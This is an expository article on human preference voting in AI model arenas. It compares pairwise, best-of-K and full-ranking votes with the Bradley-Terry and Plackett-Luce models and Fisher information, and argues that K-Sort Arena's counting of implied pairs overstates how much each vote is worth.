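# Picking the best or ranking all: K-wise human preference votes compared with pairwise votes

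## Pairwise, best-of-K and ranking votes, and how they become scores

In AI evaluation, an arena is a platform that ranks generative models by human vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees anonymous outputs from two or more models, and votes for the one they prefer. The platform combines these votes into a leaderboard. The best-known example opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, for large language models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. The platform is now called Arena and also covers images, video and code. In 2026 Arena reported a total of more than 82 million votes.

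Pairwise votes compare two outputs at a time. A platform can also show K outputs at once, say four or six, and ask for the best one or for a full order from best to worst. Each of these votes gives more information than a pairwise vote. An evaluator's choice between the forms should depend on how much more information the vote gives and how much of the rater's time and attention it takes.

### From a prompt to a leaderboard

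In Arena's Battle Mode, a user submits a prompt, such as "a fox reading a newspaper in the rain", two anonymous models respond, and the user votes before the site reveals the models' names (*How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated 20 November 2026). Votes cast after the user learns the names do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Users who cannot choose may call a tie or reject both outputs. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a similar Chinese platform, reports that 36 percent of a sample of Arena votes were either a tie or a rejection of both. On the Chinese platform, where a rater can say that A is "better" or "much better", the figure was 15 percent.

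The platform, not the user, chooses which models meet in each vote, using a rule called matchmaking. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* describes sampling models mostly evenly, but showing new and leading models more often, then reweighting the votes so that the uneven sampling does not bias the scores. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it.

A statistical model then turns the votes into a score for each AI model, with an error bar. Chiang and colleagues define an AI model's rank as one plus the number of models whose entire error bar lies above its own, so two models with overlapping error bars can share a rank.

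In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst ranked first on the *Text to Image Leaderboard* run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. It had 1195 points, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Flare was second with 1189. After about 13,000 votes per model, each score still had a margin of 9 points either way, and the site gave both models a possible rank of 1 to 2. People look for votes that carry more information because even this many votes can leave it unclear which of two models is better.

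### The same four outputs, judged three ways

Suppose models A, B, C and D each draw the fox, and one rater would rank the pictures A, B, C, D if asked. Four pictures can be ranked in 24 ways, and each form of vote rules out some of them.

Shown only A and B, the rater picks A. The analyst learns that A beat B and nothing at all about C and D.

In a K-wise comparison, the rater sees more than two outputs for the same prompt. In best mode, also called "winner" or "choice-one" feedback, the rater picks only the best of the K outputs. If the outputs are A, B, C and D, a vote for A gives three implied pairs: A beat B, A beat C and A beat D. The rater doesn't rank the three losers, and D could be nearly as good as A or much worse.

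In rank mode, the rater orders all K outputs, which gives a preference for every pair (six pairs when K = 4). In a top-m ranking, the rater orders only the best m outputs, so best mode is the case m = 1.

| Vote on A, B, C, D | What the rater does | Implied pairs | Orders still possible | Left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | Picks A over B | 1 | 12 of 24 | Everything about C and D |
| Best mode | Picks A | 3 | 6 of 24 | The order of B, C and D |
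| Top-2 ranking | Puts A first, B second | 5 | 2 of 24 | Whether C or D is better |
| Rank mode | Orders all four | 6 | 1 of 24 | Nothing about the order |

Even the full order doesn't show how strongly the rater preferred one response to another. A rater who loved A and found the rest equally dull could give the same order as one who struggled over every place.

The implied pairs also all come from one person looking at one set of pictures, so they are not independent. If A's fox happened to turn out unusually well, that luck affects all three "A beat ..." statements, whereas A's luck could even out across three separate votes on three prompts. The number of implied pairs therefore doesn't by itself measure how much information a vote provides.

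### Strength and the Bradley-Terry model

A leaderboard needs one number per model. That number is the model's strength: it has no meaning by itself, but the difference between two strengths predicts how often one model beats the other. The standard way to get from votes on pairs to strengths is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, in which the odds that A beats B depend only on the difference of their strengths. Writing s(A) for the strength of A:

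P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Differences in strength are measured in logits, the units of the natural logarithm of the odds. If A leads B by one logit, the formula gives A a 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73 percent, chance of winning a vote against B. Conversely, if A wins 73 of 100 votes against B, the best estimate of its lead is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or 0.99 logits. With many models, the computer estimates all the strengths together by finding the set that makes the recorded votes most probable.

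Differences in strength add up along a chain, so an arena can rank models that voters have never compared directly. If A leads B by one logit and B leads C by one logit, A leads C by two and should beat it 88 percent of the time.

Most arenas publish strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. DesignArena's *Methodology* gives the usual conversion, in which a model's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its weight, or exp(s) in the notation used here. One logit is therefore about 174 Elo points. The two leading image models are 6 points apart, so the leader is expected to beat the other 51 times in 100. The leader is 195 points above FLUX.2 [dev], the model that Artificial Analysis fixes at 1000, and is expected to beat it 75 times in 100.

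### The Plackett-Luce model and its assumption

Bradley-Terry has no formula for a vote on four outputs. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to K items by treating a ranking as a series of best-of-the-rest choices: the rater picks the best of all K, sets it aside, picks the best of what remains, and so on down. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, set out both formulas that an arena needs. With w(A) = exp(s(A)) as the weight of A, the probability that a rater in best mode picks A is

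P(A is best) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C) + w(D))

and the probability of a full order is a product of such terms, each with a smaller field:

P(A, B, C, D) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(C) / (w(C) + w(D))

If the four models A, B, C and D have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, their strengths are 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0 logits. In best mode, A wins 4/10 of the votes. The order A, B, C, D has probability 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3, or about 13 percent. It is the most likely of the 24 orders, but raters would still choose a different one about 87 percent of the time. The exact reverse has probability 1/10 × 2/9 × 3/7, or about 1 percent. A top-2 ranking uses only the first two factors, so raters put A first and B second in 20 percent of votes. With only two items, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, and A beats B with probability 4/7.

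The odds between A and B are 4 to 3 both in that last case and in best mode, where A wins 40 percent of the votes and B 30 percent. They match because Plackett-Luce assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two outputs do not change when other outputs appear beside them. Han and Xu trace this assumption to a choice axiom that R. Duncan Luce published in 1959.

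The assumption could fail when two outputs are nearly identical. Suppose voters see A, B and a near-copy of B that also has a weight of 3. The model predicts that A's share drops from 4/7 to 4/10. But the people who liked B's look may split between the two copies, while everyone who preferred A still votes for A. Then A keeps its 57 percent, each copy gets about 21 percent, and the odds of A against B double although neither picture changed. This can't happen in a pairwise vote, because there is no third output. K-wise scores therefore mean the same as pairwise scores only if the assumption holds when more outputs are on the screen.

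### How much one vote narrows the estimate

Fisher information measures how much one observation narrows the estimate of the strengths. The variance of a good estimate is about the inverse of the total information, so doubling the information halves the variance.

If A beats B with probability p, one vote on the pair carries p × (1 − p) units of information about the difference between their scores. An even match gives the maximum, 0.25. A match that the favourite wins 90 percent of the time gives 0.09, so estimating the difference equally well would take nearly three times as many votes. This is why Chiang and colleagues steered votes towards models of similar performance. Four hundred votes on an even match add up to 100 units, which gives a variance of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.1 logits, or 17 Elo points. Halving that error takes 1,600 votes.

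A K-wise vote gives information about several differences between models' strengths at once, and Fisher information measures it on the same scale as a pairwise vote. Its value in pairwise-equivalent votes is the number of independent pairwise votes needed to estimate the models' strengths with the same precision.

Analysts can also avoid the Plackett-Luce formula by using rank breaking. They split a K-wise vote into its implied pairs and fit those as if they were separate pairwise votes. This is practical because Bradley-Terry software is widely available. The risk is that the pairs are not independent, because they share the rater, the prompt and the chance variation in that vote.

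### K-Sort Arena

K-Sort Arena has made more use of K-wise voting than any other arena. It is a platform from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of California, Berkeley, for text-to-image and text-to-video models (Li, Liu and colleagues, *K-Sort Arena*, 2024). The user types a prompt or draws one from a pool of 5,000 that the team sampled from popular datasets. The platform then shows K images or videos from anonymous models, with K set to four by default.

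A "Mode" button switches between the two kinds of vote. In best mode, the user clicks on one output or declares a tie. In rank mode, according to the supplement to *K-Sort Arena*, each image has four buttons under it, one for each rank. A full ranking takes four clicks, and ties are also allowed. Li and colleagues count a best-mode vote as K−1 pairwise votes and a rank-mode vote as K(K−1)/2, which is three and six for four outputs.

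The platform represents each model's score as a bell curve with a mean and an uncertainty, rather than using either formula above. It sorts the leaderboard by the mean minus three times the uncertainty, so a model with few votes starts low. After each vote, it adjusts a model's curve by adding up one term per opponent, which is a form of rank breaking.

Li and colleagues argue for showing people four outputs at once because images and videos "possess higher perceptual intuitiveness than texts", so a person can judge several together. They also argue that pairwise votes are too slow for a field in which new models keep arriving. In their simulations, their whole system settled on the right ranking with 16.3 times fewer comparisons than an Elo system.

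The claim is plausible for pictures, because a viewer can take in four at a glance. It is less obvious for video, because a clip takes time to watch and four clips playing side by side split the viewer's attention. The platform's first votes don't show how casual visitors cope with four-way comparisons, because Li and colleagues collected all of them, a little over 1,000, from professors and graduate students in visual generation. They trained these voters beforehand and told them to weigh fidelity to the prompt and aesthetics equally.

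### What arenas use in late 2026

Most public arenas still ask for a vote on two outputs. Arena stated in November 2026 that most of its leaderboards rest on pairwise votes and a Bradley-Terry fit. Its image arena shows two pictures at a time, and so do the image battles it added to its agent product in October, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. The exception is the leaderboard for agents, which carry out long tasks, where Arena uses one output rather than four. The user works with a single model, sometimes over hundreds of turns, and Arena scores signals such as whether the user confirms that the task is done.

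Other platforms also use pairwise votes. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* specifies blind votes on pairs of images, and evaluators must spend a minimum time on each image before voting. TTS Arena's *Ranking* describes head-to-head votes on synthetic speech.

DesignArena, which compares AI-made designs, derives a full ranking of four outputs from five pairwise votes. The first vote compares A with B, and the second compares C with D. The third compares the two winners, the fourth compares the two losers, and the fifth breaks the remaining tie. If the rater's order is A, B, C, D, the five votes are A over B, C over D, A over C, B over D and B over C. These votes determine the full order even though the rater never compares A with D directly. Each of the five counts as an ordinary pairwise vote. Contra runs a similar tournament for image models, with six battles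 among four models. Both platforms get more votes from each prompt while asking the rater to choose between only two outputs at a time.

Text arenas in particular have stayed with pairs. Chiang and colleagues gave two reasons for designing Chatbot Arena this way. They wanted as little friction as possible for the user, and they saw no way to get a large crowd to apply one grading scale. The second reason counts against scores out of ten but not against ranking four answers, which needs no common scale either. Friction is the better argument for pairs. The average answer in Chatbot Arena's early data was 269 tokens (word fragments) long, so users had to read about 540 tokens to compare two answers and would have had to read nearly 1,100 to compare four. Users may also keep chatting until a winner emerges, and with four models they would have four conversations to follow. Arena does not pay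 its voters, who can leave whenever the task becomes tedious.

A text arena can show more than two answers at once. FlagEval-Arena added a "multi-model battle" as a trial feature in 2025 because users found it clumsy to try one prompt on many models two at a time. For this feature, Zheng and colleagues had to replace the single-click vote with ratings. The user rates each answer on a five-point scale, and the platform converts the ratings into pairwise preferences.

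Reading time can't fully explain the use of pairs, since Arena and Artificial Analysis also show images in pairs. Part of the reason is probably that methods for scoring pairs are already in place. Arena says it uses Bradley-Terry because the model has a long record with paired comparisons, is quick to compute and is easy to extend with extra terms. Arena needed such a term in May 2026, when it began counting votes from battles inserted into ordinary chats. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left and that one added term corrected for the bias. A screen with four outputs would have four positions to correct for.

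## How many pairwise votes one K-wise vote is worth

K-Sort Arena counts a best-mode vote as K−1 pairwise votes and a rank-mode vote as K(K−1)/2. Li and colleagues divide these counts by the number of clicks to compare each mode's efficiency with that of pairwise voting. Best mode takes one click, as a pairwise vote does, so they call it K−1 times as efficient. Rank mode takes K clicks, so they call it (K−1)/2 times as efficient. With four outputs, best mode is three times as efficient as pairwise voting by this measure, and rank mode is 1.5 times as efficient.

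Both claims assume, as Li and colleagues state, that every pairwise comparison brings some benefit to the ranking and that these benefits add up.

Pairs that come from one vote differ from separate pairwise votes because some of them follow from the others. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C. Six separate votes on the pairs among four outputs can come out in 64 ways, but a ranking of the four can come out in only 24.

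Fisher information correctly measures how many pairwise votes a K-wise vote is worth. If the four models are equally strong and raters follow the Plackett-Luce model, a best-mode vote is worth 1.5 pairwise votes, not the 3 pairwise comparisons it implies, and a full ranking is worth 3.83, not the 6 it implies.

### The count for equally strong models

Suppose K equally strong models appear together in one K-wise vote. The baseline is a pairwise vote between two of these models, picked at random by the platform.

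In a pairwise vote, each of the two models wins with probability 1/2. The vote therefore carries 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 units of information about each model's strength, or 0.5 units in total.

In a best-mode vote, each of the K models wins with probability 1/K. The vote carries 1/K × (1 − 1/K) units about each strength. Adding this up over K models gives

total information in a best-mode vote = K × 1/K × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − 1/K

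Dividing by the 0.5 units of a pairwise vote gives the value of a best-mode vote:

2 × (1 − 1/K) pairwise votes

For four outputs, this is 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. Dividing one total by the other is valid because the models are interchangeable. Both kinds of vote spread their information evenly over all the models, so the same ratio applies to the variance of the gap between any two models.

Under Plackett-Luce, a full ranking is a series of best-of-the-rest choices. A choice among j remaining outputs carries 1 − 1/j units, by the same reasoning as before, and the information from successive choices adds up. The choices run from j = K down to j = 2, since the last output takes the last place without a choice:

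total information in a full ranking = (1 − 1/K) + (1 − 1/(K−1)) + ... + (1 − 1/2) = K − H_K

Here H_K stands for the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K. Dividing by 0.5 again, a full ranking is worth

2 × (K − H_K) pairwise votes

For four outputs, H_K is 2.083 and the full ranking is worth 3.83 pairwise votes. Choosing the best output contributes 1.5, choosing the second-best contributes 1.33, and choosing between the last two contributes exactly 1 because it is an ordinary pairwise vote. A top-2 ranking is worth 2.83, almost three quarters of the full ranking.

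The table compares these values with K-Sort Arena's conversion. The last two columns give a different measure, the Shannon information of each vote in bits.

| Outputs (K) | Best mode: claimed | Best mode: Fisher information | Rank mode: claimed | Rank mode: Fisher information | Best mode: bits | Rank mode: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 3 | 2.33 | 1.58 | 2.58 |
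| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.83 | 2 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.67 | 15 | 7.1 | 2.58 | 9.49 |

The claimed value of a best-mode vote grows with every added output, but its actual value stays below 2 pairwise votes however many outputs the rater sees. Going from four outputs to six adds only 0.17 of a pairwise vote, and the rater has two more outputs to look at. In rank mode, the actual value keeps growing, and for large K a full ranking is worth nearly 2K pairwise votes. The claimed value grows much faster, with the square of K. At K = 10, a ranking is claimed to be worth 45 pairwise votes, but its information is worth 14.

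K-Sort Arena's conversion also undervalues ranking relative to picking a winner. It counts a ranking of four outputs as two best-mode votes, but the ranking carries as much information as 2.56 of them. The 2.56 figure holds if raters order the losers as carefully as they pick the winner and the analyst fits the whole ranking, since rank breaking loses a little information.

Han and Xu derive a variance formula for arenas with many models, and it gives the same values when all strengths are equal. The formula requires that strengths stay within a fixed range, the number of outputs per vote stays bounded, and no model appears vastly more often than another.

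They also ran simulations with unequal strengths, spread over a range of one logit. One had 1,000 items and about 39,800 comparisons of five items each. The average standard error was 0.234 logits using only the winner, 0.166 using the top two places, and 0.124 using the full order. A full ranking was therefore worth 3.6 winner-only votes, the square of 0.234/0.124. The equal-strength formula gives 3.4 for K = 5, while K-Sort Arena's conversion gives 2.5.

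### Where the missing pairs go

A best-mode vote for A over B, C and D implies that A beat B, A beat C and A beat D, but it is worth only one and a half pairwise votes, because separate pairwise votes support one another in a way that the pairs implied by best-mode votes do not.

Suppose an arena has four equally strong models and collects 600 pairwise votes, 100 on each of the six pairs. The 100 votes on A against B carry 100 × 0.25 = 25 units of information about the gap between A and B. Votes on other pairs also help, because adding the gap between A and C to the gap between C and B gives a second estimate of the gap between A and B. Each of those two gaps has a variance of 1/25, or 0.04, so their sum has a variance of 0.08, which is worth another 1/0.08 = 12.5 units. The same calculation through D adds 12.5 more. The total is 50 units, twice what the direct votes provide.

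Now suppose the arena shows all four models and asks for the best. A vote helps to separate A from B only if one of them wins. This happens in about 200 of 400 best-mode votes, and each of those is as informative as a pairwise vote between A and B. The total is 200 × 0.25 = 50 units, the same as before.

The routes through C and D add no information this time. The best estimate of A's lead over B is log(A's wins / B's wins). The estimate through C is log(A's wins / C's wins) + log(C's wins / B's wins). C's wins cancel, leaving the direct estimate.

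It takes 400 best-mode votes to measure the gap between A and B as precisely as 600 pairwise votes do, so each best-mode vote is worth 1.5 pairwise votes. With only 200 best-mode votes, the number K-Sort Arena's conversion gives, the standard error on the gap would be 0.2 logits, or 35 Elo points, compared with 25 points from the 600 pairwise votes. Matching those 600 votes with full rankings takes about 157 rankings, while the conversion gives 100.

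A platform that only asks about two outputs at a time could overcount votes in the same way. DesignArena, for instance, counts all five of the votes behind each ranking of four outputs. If the rater has a settled order in mind, the five votes give only that order, so together they are worth 3.83 votes. If the rater judges each pair afresh, with new random variation, they could be worth all five. Their actual value is probably in between, and closer to 3.83 for pictures the rater has just looked at.

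### The comparison per click

K-Sort Arena bases its efficiency claims on the number of pairs divided by the number of clicks. The corrected values change this ratio, especially for rank mode.

| Vote on four outputs | Clicks | Claimed value per click | Value per click from Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best mode | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Rank mode | 4 | 1.5 | 0.96 |

A full ranking in K-Sort Arena's interface is therefore worth slightly less per click than pairwise voting, which yields one pairwise vote per click. If the interface filled in the last place automatically, a ranking without ties would take three clicks and be worth 1.28 pairwise votes per click. A top-2 ranking would be worth 1.42 per click.

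Time is a more useful measure of effort than clicks, though, because raters spend most of their effort looking at the outputs and deciding, and may need much longer for four pictures than for two. With four equal models, a best-mode vote gives more information per hour than pairwise voting if it takes less than 1.5 times as long as a pairwise vote, and a full ranking does if it takes less than 3.83 times as long. An evaluator using K-Sort Arena's conversion would accept best-mode votes that took up to three times as long and full rankings that took up to six times as long, and could end up with less information per hour than from pairwise votes.

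### Why bits answer a different question

Another way to value a vote is by its Shannon information, which is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to record the outcome. When K models are equally strong, a best-mode vote has K equally likely outcomes, so it carries log2(K) bits. A full ranking has K! equally likely outcomes (K! is K × (K−1) × ... × 1), so it carries log2(K!) bits. For K = 4, a best-mode vote carries 2 bits and a full ranking carries 4.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for a pairwise vote.

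K-Sort Arena's conversion is also too high by this measure. Bits are the wrong unit for planning an arena, though, because they measure how unpredictable a vote is, and most of that unpredictability is chance. A rater who ordered four pictures at random would produce 4.58 bits but no information about the models.

A model that leads another by 0.1 logits wins 52.5 percent of their pairwise votes. If an analyst knows the size of the lead but not which model has it, both results of a vote are equally likely beforehand, so the vote carries a full bit of information. Only about 0.002 bits of it concern which model is better. The rest reflects chance variation in the prompt, the pair of outputs and the rater. Fisher information measures the useful part, which is why it predicts the size of an error bar.

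Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, make a similar point about numeric scores. They prove that, apart from constant factors, the error shrinks at the same rate with scores as with pairwise votes as data accumulate, even though a score can take any value and a pairwise vote holds at most one bit. Which kind works better depends on how noisy each judgement is.

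The gap between a vote's information in bits and its worth in pairwise votes widens as voters see more outputs. With 64 outputs, a best-mode vote carries 6 bits but is worth only 1.97 pairwise votes.

### The value depends on who is on the screen

The figure of 1.5 holds for four equally strong models. When strengths differ, the value of a vote depends on which models appear and what the evaluator wants to know.

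The total information in a best-mode vote is 1 minus the sum of the squared win chances. Suppose model A wins 70 percent of best-of-four votes and models B, C and D win 10 percent each. The squares add up to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, so the vote carries 0.48 units. Three of the six possible pairs include A, which wins 7 times in 8, so a vote on one of these pairs carries 2 × 7/8 × 1/8 = 0.22 units. The other three pairs are even, and a vote on one of them carries 0.5 units. A vote on a random pair therefore carries 0.36 units on average, and the best-mode vote is worth 0.48/0.36, or about 1.3 pairwise votes.

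Now suppose A and B win 45 percent each, and C and D win 5 percent each. The best-mode vote carries 0.59 units. In four of the six pairs, the favourite wins 9 times in 10, so a vote on a random pair carries only 0.29 units on average. The best-mode vote is therefore worth about 2.1 pairwise votes.

These totals don't show how the information is distributed. The table below gives the number of random pairwise votes that one vote on four outputs is worth, first for all four strengths together and then, for best mode, for two particular gaps.

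| Win chances of A, B, C, D in best mode | Best mode: all strengths | Best mode: A against B | Best mode: C against D | Rank mode: all strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.7 |

With two strong and two weak models, a best-mode vote is worth four votes on random pairs for telling the strong models apart, but less than half of one such vote for telling the weak models apart. The weak models, C and D, hardly ever win, so best-mode votes give almost no information about their order. This may not matter to an evaluator who only wants to know which model is best, but it should matter to one who wants a reliable ranking of all the models.

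Rank mode gains from unequal strengths because the rater must still choose between C and D after placing the two leaders. C and D are evenly matched, and random pairing would produce such a match only occasionally.

Random pairing is a weak baseline, however. A platform that already suspects A and B are the leaders can show A against B. One such vote gives 0.25 units of information about the gap between them, while a best-mode vote on all four models gives 0.225. Under Plackett-Luce, a best-mode vote never gives more information about the gap between two models than a direct vote on those two, because it helps only when one of them wins. A platform could therefore get much of the apparent gain of 4.0 in the table by choosing pairs better, without showing more outputs per vote.

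The comparison is even less favourable to best mode when an arena adds one new model to an established leaderboard. Suppose the three other models on the screen have well-known strengths and are as good as the newcomer. The newcomer wins with probability 1/4, so the vote gives 1/4 × 3/4 ≈ 0.19 units of information about its strength, while a pairwise vote against one of the others gives 0.25. A best-of-four vote is therefore worth three quarters of a pairwise vote, even though the rater has looked at twice as many pictures. If the newcomer loses, its score doesn't depend on which of the others won. A full ranking is worth 1.9 pairwise votes because it also shows how far down the newcomer finished.

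How many pairwise votes one K-wise vote is worth therefore depends on what the evaluator is measuring. The values of 1.5 and 3.83 are reasonable for ranking a whole leaderboard of similar models. For comparing the top models or placing a new one, the right benchmark is a pairwise vote on the models in question, and a best-mode vote gives no more information than that.

### What the theorems establish

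Several theorems address how the number of votes needed depends on K. They describe how that number grows as an arena gets larger or its requirements get stricter, but they leave out constant factors, so a voting method that always needs three times as many votes as another has the same "order".

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study the search for a near-best item. There are n items, and a platform chooses K of them for each vote, taking earlier results into account. It must find an item that would beat or nearly match the best one: against the best item, its chance of winning has to be above 1/2 − ε. It must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. If votes follow Plackett-Luce and each vote reveals only the winner, then in the worst case any method needs a number of votes of the order of

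n/ε² × ln(1/δ)

K does not appear in this expression, so larger sets don't change the order of the number of votes needed. Doubling the number of items doubles the votes, and halving the tolerance ε quadruples them. Saha and Gopalan explain that a vote on a larger set tests more items at once, but a good item also has more rivals and is less likely to win, and these two effects cancel out. In the hard case in their proof, one item is slightly better than the others, which are all equal. In that same case, the Fisher information of a best-mode vote stays below that of two pairwise votes.

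The cancellation can be seen in one of their algorithms, which keeps a provisional champion and shows it with K−1 challengers at a time. After a fixed number of votes, proportional to K, a challenger with a clear enough lead replaces the champion. With 61 items, the champion has to face 60 challengers. That takes 60 rounds in pairs but only 20 in sets of four, though each round in sets of four needs twice as many votes. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the schedule requires about 749,000 pairwise votes or 499,000 best-of-four votes. The ratio is 1.5, the same as the value of a best-of-four vote in the count for equal models. Both totals are far more than most evaluators could collect, because the schedule has to be safe in the worst case.

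If raters order the top m of the K outputs instead of only picking the best, the lower limit on the number of votes needed falls by a factor of m, and Saha and Gopalan give algorithms that come within logarithmic factors of that limit. This agrees with the Fisher count when K is large, because each of the first few choices is then worth nearly two pairwise votes. When K is small, the saving is less than a factor of m. For example, ranking all four of four outputs (m = 4) gives only 2.56 times as much information as picking the best, because the later choices have fewer candidates and the last place involves no choice.

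Best mode might have a different value for ordering a whole leaderboard than for the narrower task of finding the best model. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018), the goal is to order all n items so that a pair is in the wrong order only if the two items' weights are within a tolerance of each other. As with finding the best item, larger sets don't reduce the order of the number of votes needed with winner feedback, but a top-m ranking reduces it by a factor of m. The proof that no method can save more applies only to algorithms that treat items the same way whatever their labels.

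In one case, winner feedback on large sets does reduce the number of votes needed by about a factor of K. In *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Saha and Gopalan (2019) let the number of votes depend on the items' actual strengths, or weights, instead of assuming the worst case. Their bound for finding the single best item includes the sum of the K largest weights, divided by K, as a factor, with the best item's weight set to 1.

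If the weights are 1, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, the factor for K = 4 is 0.99, and larger sets save almost no votes. If they are 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the factor is 0.26, and the number of votes needed falls nearly fourfold. An item much stronger than its rivals wins almost every vote, and each win counts against several of them at once.

This is the closest the theory comes to supporting the K−1 conversion, but a weight ratio of 100 to 1 is a lead of 800 Elo points. FLUX.2 [dev] is 195 points behind the leading image model, which makes its weight about 0.33 times the leader's. The saving is also largest when one model is far ahead, and a platform then needs few votes of any kind to identify the best model.

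The same 2019 paper includes simulations of top-m rankings in which doubling m roughly halved the number of votes needed. Saha and Gopalan drew these votes from the Plackett-Luce model itself, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but don't show that people rank this way.

Shah and colleagues consider a platform that decides in advance which models to show together and wants to estimate every model's strength. With d models and n votes, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error, summed over all models, is on the order of d²/n. Asking for the best of K outputs instead of the better of two changes only the constant factor, for any fixed K. Their theorem covers Plackett-Luce and a wider class of choice models. It assumes that the strengths lie within a known range and that the votes connect all the models, directly or through other models.

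Shah and colleagues keep the set size fixed because people can compare only a few things at once, and they cite advice from psychology to show people no more than seven at a time. They also warn that choosing the set size needs a finer analysis than theirs. That warning matters when applying the theorem to K-Sort Arena. With four outputs, both 1.5 and 3 are constants, so the theorem is compatible with either.

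The gain can't always be K−1, because it would then grow without limit as K increases, which Saha and Gopalan's lower bound rules out. That bound doesn't determine the gain at K = 4, but the Fisher information calculation does for raters who follow the Plackett-Luce model.

### Recounting K-Sort Arena's votes

In K-Sort Arena's published totals, each vote counts as six pairwise comparisons. In August 2024, Li and colleagues reported over 1,000 votes, or over 6,000 pairwise comparisons. *K-Sort Eval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,800 votes on 35 image models, counted as more than 10,800 pairwise comparisons, and more than 700 votes on 14 video models, counted as more than 4,200.

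The factor of six assumes that every vote was a full ranking. This is plausible, since *K-Sort Eval* describes each record as a prompt, four outputs and the user's ranking of them. The table recalculates the totals first on that assumption and then as if every vote had been a best-mode vote. It assumes the models are equally strong and rounds the results.

| Published total | Votes | Pairs as published | Pairwise-equivalent votes, full rankings | Pairwise-equivalent votes, best mode |
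|---|---|---|---|---|
| All votes, August 2024 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 3,800 | 1,500 |
| Image models, 2026 | 1,800 | 10,800 | 6,900 | 2,700 |
| Video models, 2026 | 700 | 4,200 | 2,700 | 1,050 |

The recount removes more than a third of the published pairs. The platform's 1,800 image rankings are still worth nearly four times as much as 1,800 pairwise votes would be, but they can't replace 10,800 independent pairwise votes.

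The difference matters most for error bars. Suppose all 35 image models were equally strong and appeared equally often. Treating the 10,800 pairs from the 1,800 rankings as separate votes would give a 95 percent margin of about 27 Elo points on each score, when the correct margin is about 33 points. The mistake would be larger with best-mode votes, where counting each vote as three pairs instead of 1.5 makes the margin look about 30 percent narrower than it is.

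## Fitting scores and error bars to K-wise votes

An analyst can turn K-wise votes into scores by finding the strengths that make the whole votes most probable under the Plackett-Luce model, or by rank breaking, which splits each vote into its implied pairs and fits them with Bradley-Terry software. If raters follow the Plackett-Luce model, both methods find the right strengths for best-mode votes, top-m rankings and full rankings, and rank breaking loses only a little precision. The main danger of rank breaking is that ordinary Bradley-Terry software treats the pairs as independent votes, which makes the error bars too narrow.

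### Two likelihoods for one ranking

A likelihood is the probability that a statistical model gives to the recorded votes, treated as a function of the strengths. For a rater who orders four outputs A, B, C, D, the Plackett-Luce likelihood is the product of three factors, one for each best-of-the-rest choice. Rank breaking replaces them with one factor for each implied pair:

w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)) × w(A) / (w(A) + w(C)) × w(A) / (w(A) + w(D)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(D)) × w(C) / (w(C) + w(D))

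For a best-mode vote, the Plackett-Luce likelihood keeps only its first factor, and the broken likelihood keeps the three factors in which A wins.

With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two products for this ranking are 0.133 and 0.091, and only the first is the ranking's probability. The pairwise product is smaller because treating the pairs as independent leaves some probability for results that no ranking can contain, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

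### Why breaking still finds the right strengths

Han and Xu show that fitting to full rankings broken into pairs chooses strengths that make each model's predicted average place equal its average place in the votes. The prediction comes from adding up the model's probabilities of beating each opponent. If A has a weight of 4 and its three opponents have weights of 3, 2 and 1, A should finish above 4/7 + 4/6 + 4/5 = 2.04 of them on average, so its predicted average place is 4 − 2.04 = 1.96.

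The average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are correlated, so correlation between the pairs makes A's place vary more from vote to vote but doesn't change its average. The fit therefore works as long as each of the three probabilities is right, and under Plackett-Luce they all are. For example, the chance that A finishes above B in a ranking of four is 4/7, the same as in a pairwise vote.

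Suppose 1,000 raters cast best-mode votes on the same four outputs, and A, B, C and D win 400, 300, 200 and 100 times. Breaking the votes into pairs records A over B 400 times and B over A 300 times, which gives the correct odds of 4 to 3. The 300 votes that C or D won produce no pair between A and B. When every vote shows the same four models, the two methods give exactly the same strengths.

In *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves*, Saha and Gaillard (2024) use this method for a platform that picks a set of products to show and learns only which one the customer chose. They record a win for the chosen item over every other item shown, and nothing between the losers. They prove that each item's share of wins against another stays within a margin of the true pairwise probability, and that this margin shrinks as the two items are compared more often.

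Neither method removes the need for IIA.

### Partial orders that equal weights get wrong

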